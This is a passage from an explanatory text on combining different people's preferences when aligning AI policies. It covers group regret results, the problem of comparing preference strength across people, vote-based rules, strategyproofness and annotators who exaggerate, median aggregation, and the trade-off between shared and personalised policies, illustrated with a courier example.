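| Opinion polls, group 3 | 1.73 | 3.18 | 3.54 |
| Opinion polls, group 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Personalities, group 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.98 |
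| Personalities, group 2 | 3.44 | 4.14 | 6.26 |
| Personalities, group 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.44 |
| Personalities, group 4 | 1.74 | 1.46 | 4.80 |

The worst group regret on the opinion data was 46% lower than with one model for everyone (1.73 instead of 3.18), and no group did worse. On the personality data it was 17% lower (3.44 instead of 4.14), but another group's regret rose slightly. Regret is calculated from the implicit rewards of the group models, and the groups are also inferred, with one too many found in the personality data. A low regret therefore shows that the shared model does well by the learned rewards, which may differ from what the simulated people wanted.

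### Comparing strength across people

The average and min-max regret both avoid the problem of constants, but both require comparing how strongly different people want things. Suppose the 30% type has a weight of −6 and a rationality coefficient of one third, instead of −2 and 1. Their choices would be the same, but the average weight would be −0.4 instead of 0.8, so the average would favour slow. Min-max regret would also favour slow, because the largest regrets would be 4 for slow, 6 for normal and 12 for fast.

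Noisy choices put different people's rewards on a common scale only if everyone is equally noisy. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator a separate rationality coefficient, but those models assume that everyone shares one reward, so an annotator whose answers are closer to an even split must be less reliable. If rewards can differ, that annotator might instead have weaker preferences.

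A minority with strong feelings can change which answer has the higher average reward. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people value one answer at 0.5 and another at 1, while the remaining 10% value the first at 0.5 and the second, which they find offensive, at −10. The average favours the first answer, 0.5 to −0.1, although nine people in ten prefer the second. If the offended group valued the second answer above −4, the average would favour it. Under the Boltzmann model, someone in that group would still choose the offensive answer about 1% of the time at −4, and almost never at −10. Which answer has the higher estimated average therefore depends on how often the minority makes a very rare mistake, and that rate may reflect their attention more than how offensive they find the answer.

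Ratings don't solve the problem because people use rating scales differently. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out that on a scale from 0 to 100, one person may use only 0 to 10 and another only 90 to 100. *PEBS* (2026) describes annotators who compress, stretch or shift the scale, so a reward model fitted to all of them matches none of them. Adjusting for each person's use of the scale can correct for these habits, but it may also remove real differences in how much people care.

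Researchers therefore often set a scale by convention. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) rescales each stakeholder's list of weights to length 1 before averaging. In the earlier town where 70% of customers have a weight of 1 and 30% have −10, the average weight is −2.3. After rescaling, the weights are 1 and −1 and the average is 0.4, so the courier goes fast instead of slow. Theoretical work on distortion, including the results Halpern and colleagues survey, instead assumes that everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone is equally noisy. Such conventions give people a more equal say but ignore at least some differences in how strongly they feel.

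Aouad and colleagues use utilitarian axioms to defend the average. They acknowledge that the utilitarian theorem concerns utilities over lotteries, while their own utilities are over certain outcomes. The theorem's utilities describe which gambles a person would accept, whereas a Boltzmann reward describes how consistently they choose. A very consistent person might still be cautious about gambles, so the two scales need not agree.

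### Rules that use only votes

Some rules, such as Nash learning, avoid comparing strength. Nash learning looks for a policy that no rival would beat on average. Halpern and colleagues explain that this policy is a *maximal lottery* when there is no penalty for moving away from the starting model. If one response beats every other in pairwise votes, the lottery always picks it. Majorities can also form a cycle, with $a$ beating $b$, $b$ beating $c$ and $c$ beating $a$, even if every voter is consistent. The lottery then picks at random among the responses in the cycle.

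In the divided town, fast beats both other paces, so the rule picks fast. It also picks fast in the town with weights of 1 and −10, because a vote records how often people prefer an option, not how much they would lose.

Pooled rewards have a further problem when the reward model is too simple to score each response independently. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem that a linear reward fitted to everyone's comparisons can rank $b$ above $a$ even if every annotator prefers $a$. The same few weights must fit all pairs, so the fitted reward can get the unanimous pair wrong in order to fit other pairs better. If each annotator's separate reward is correct, averaging those rewards ranks $a$ above $b$, because an average of positive differences is positive. Max-min and min-max regret also rank $a$ above $b$.

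### Incentives to misreport

If the strength of a preference counts, people have a reason to exaggerate it, and they can do so without lying about which pace they prefer. A customer with a weight of −2 who answers honestly chooses normal over fast 88% of the time. By choosing normal 99.8% of the time, the customer would appear to have a weight of −6. If every customer of the 30% type did this, both the average and min-max regret would switch to slow, as in the calculation above.

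A method is *strategyproof* if nobody can benefit from misreporting, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that neither MaxMin-RLHF nor an existing method for maximising average welfare is strategyproof. With the second method, one dishonest annotator can in the worst case reduce average welfare from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. The annotator does this by claiming to care strongly about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone, which pulls the policy in a direction the annotator likes.

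However, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed annotator or always choose between the same two options. Either approach can turn out badly for almost everyone.

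One proposed compromise fits weights to each annotator separately and takes the median for each feature. Suppose three customers have weights of 1, 1 and −1.5 on pace. The average is 0.17, which favours a fast pace, but the third customer can make it negative by claiming a weight of −3. The median is 1 with or without the lie. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each annotator answers more questions, provided the questions cover the possible policies well and policies can vary each feature independently within fixed limits.

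Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that the policy approaches the best average welfare as the numbers of annotators and answers grow, but this can't be true of every population, because the median may be far from the average. If 70% of customers are at 1 and 30% are at −10, the average is −2.3 but the median is 1, so the courier goes fast however many customers answer. The median resists exaggeration by ignoring how extreme reported preferences are, even when the reports are accurate.

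### One shared policy or several

Giving each customer their own policy avoids most of these problems. Nobody has to compare the strength of different people's preferences, and customers gain nothing by exaggerating to outweigh others. In the divided town, it also raises the average return from 0.8 to 2.0, as calculated earlier.

Shirali and colleagues argue, however, that a shared policy is necessary when the system can't tell which type a user belongs to, and may be preferable where a broadly accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. Halpern and colleagues add that personalised language models may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. Personalisation can also affect people other than the user. The courier's pace mainly affects the customer, but its clearance affects pedestrians, so a customer who doesn't care about clearance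 shouldn't be able to choose a courier that brushes past them.

A company can also combine the approaches, with a shared minimum clearance and a choice of pace. For language models, Halpern and colleagues list several ways to use a set of policies: show several answers, write a consensus statement, follow the user's stated preference, or pick a policy at random. Random choice keeps the output varied, which may help with creative work, but it works poorly for parcel delivery. A courier that went fast 70% of the time and slow 30%, regardless of who ordered, would earn an average return of only 0.32.

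Setting a limit, such as the minimum clearance, is also a decision about whose wishes count. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what they constrain, who sets the limits, and whether the limits suppress some groups' views more than others'. It suggests that when the stakes are high, the limits and the rule for combining preferences may need public participation or institutional approval, and should not be chosen on predictive accuracy alone.
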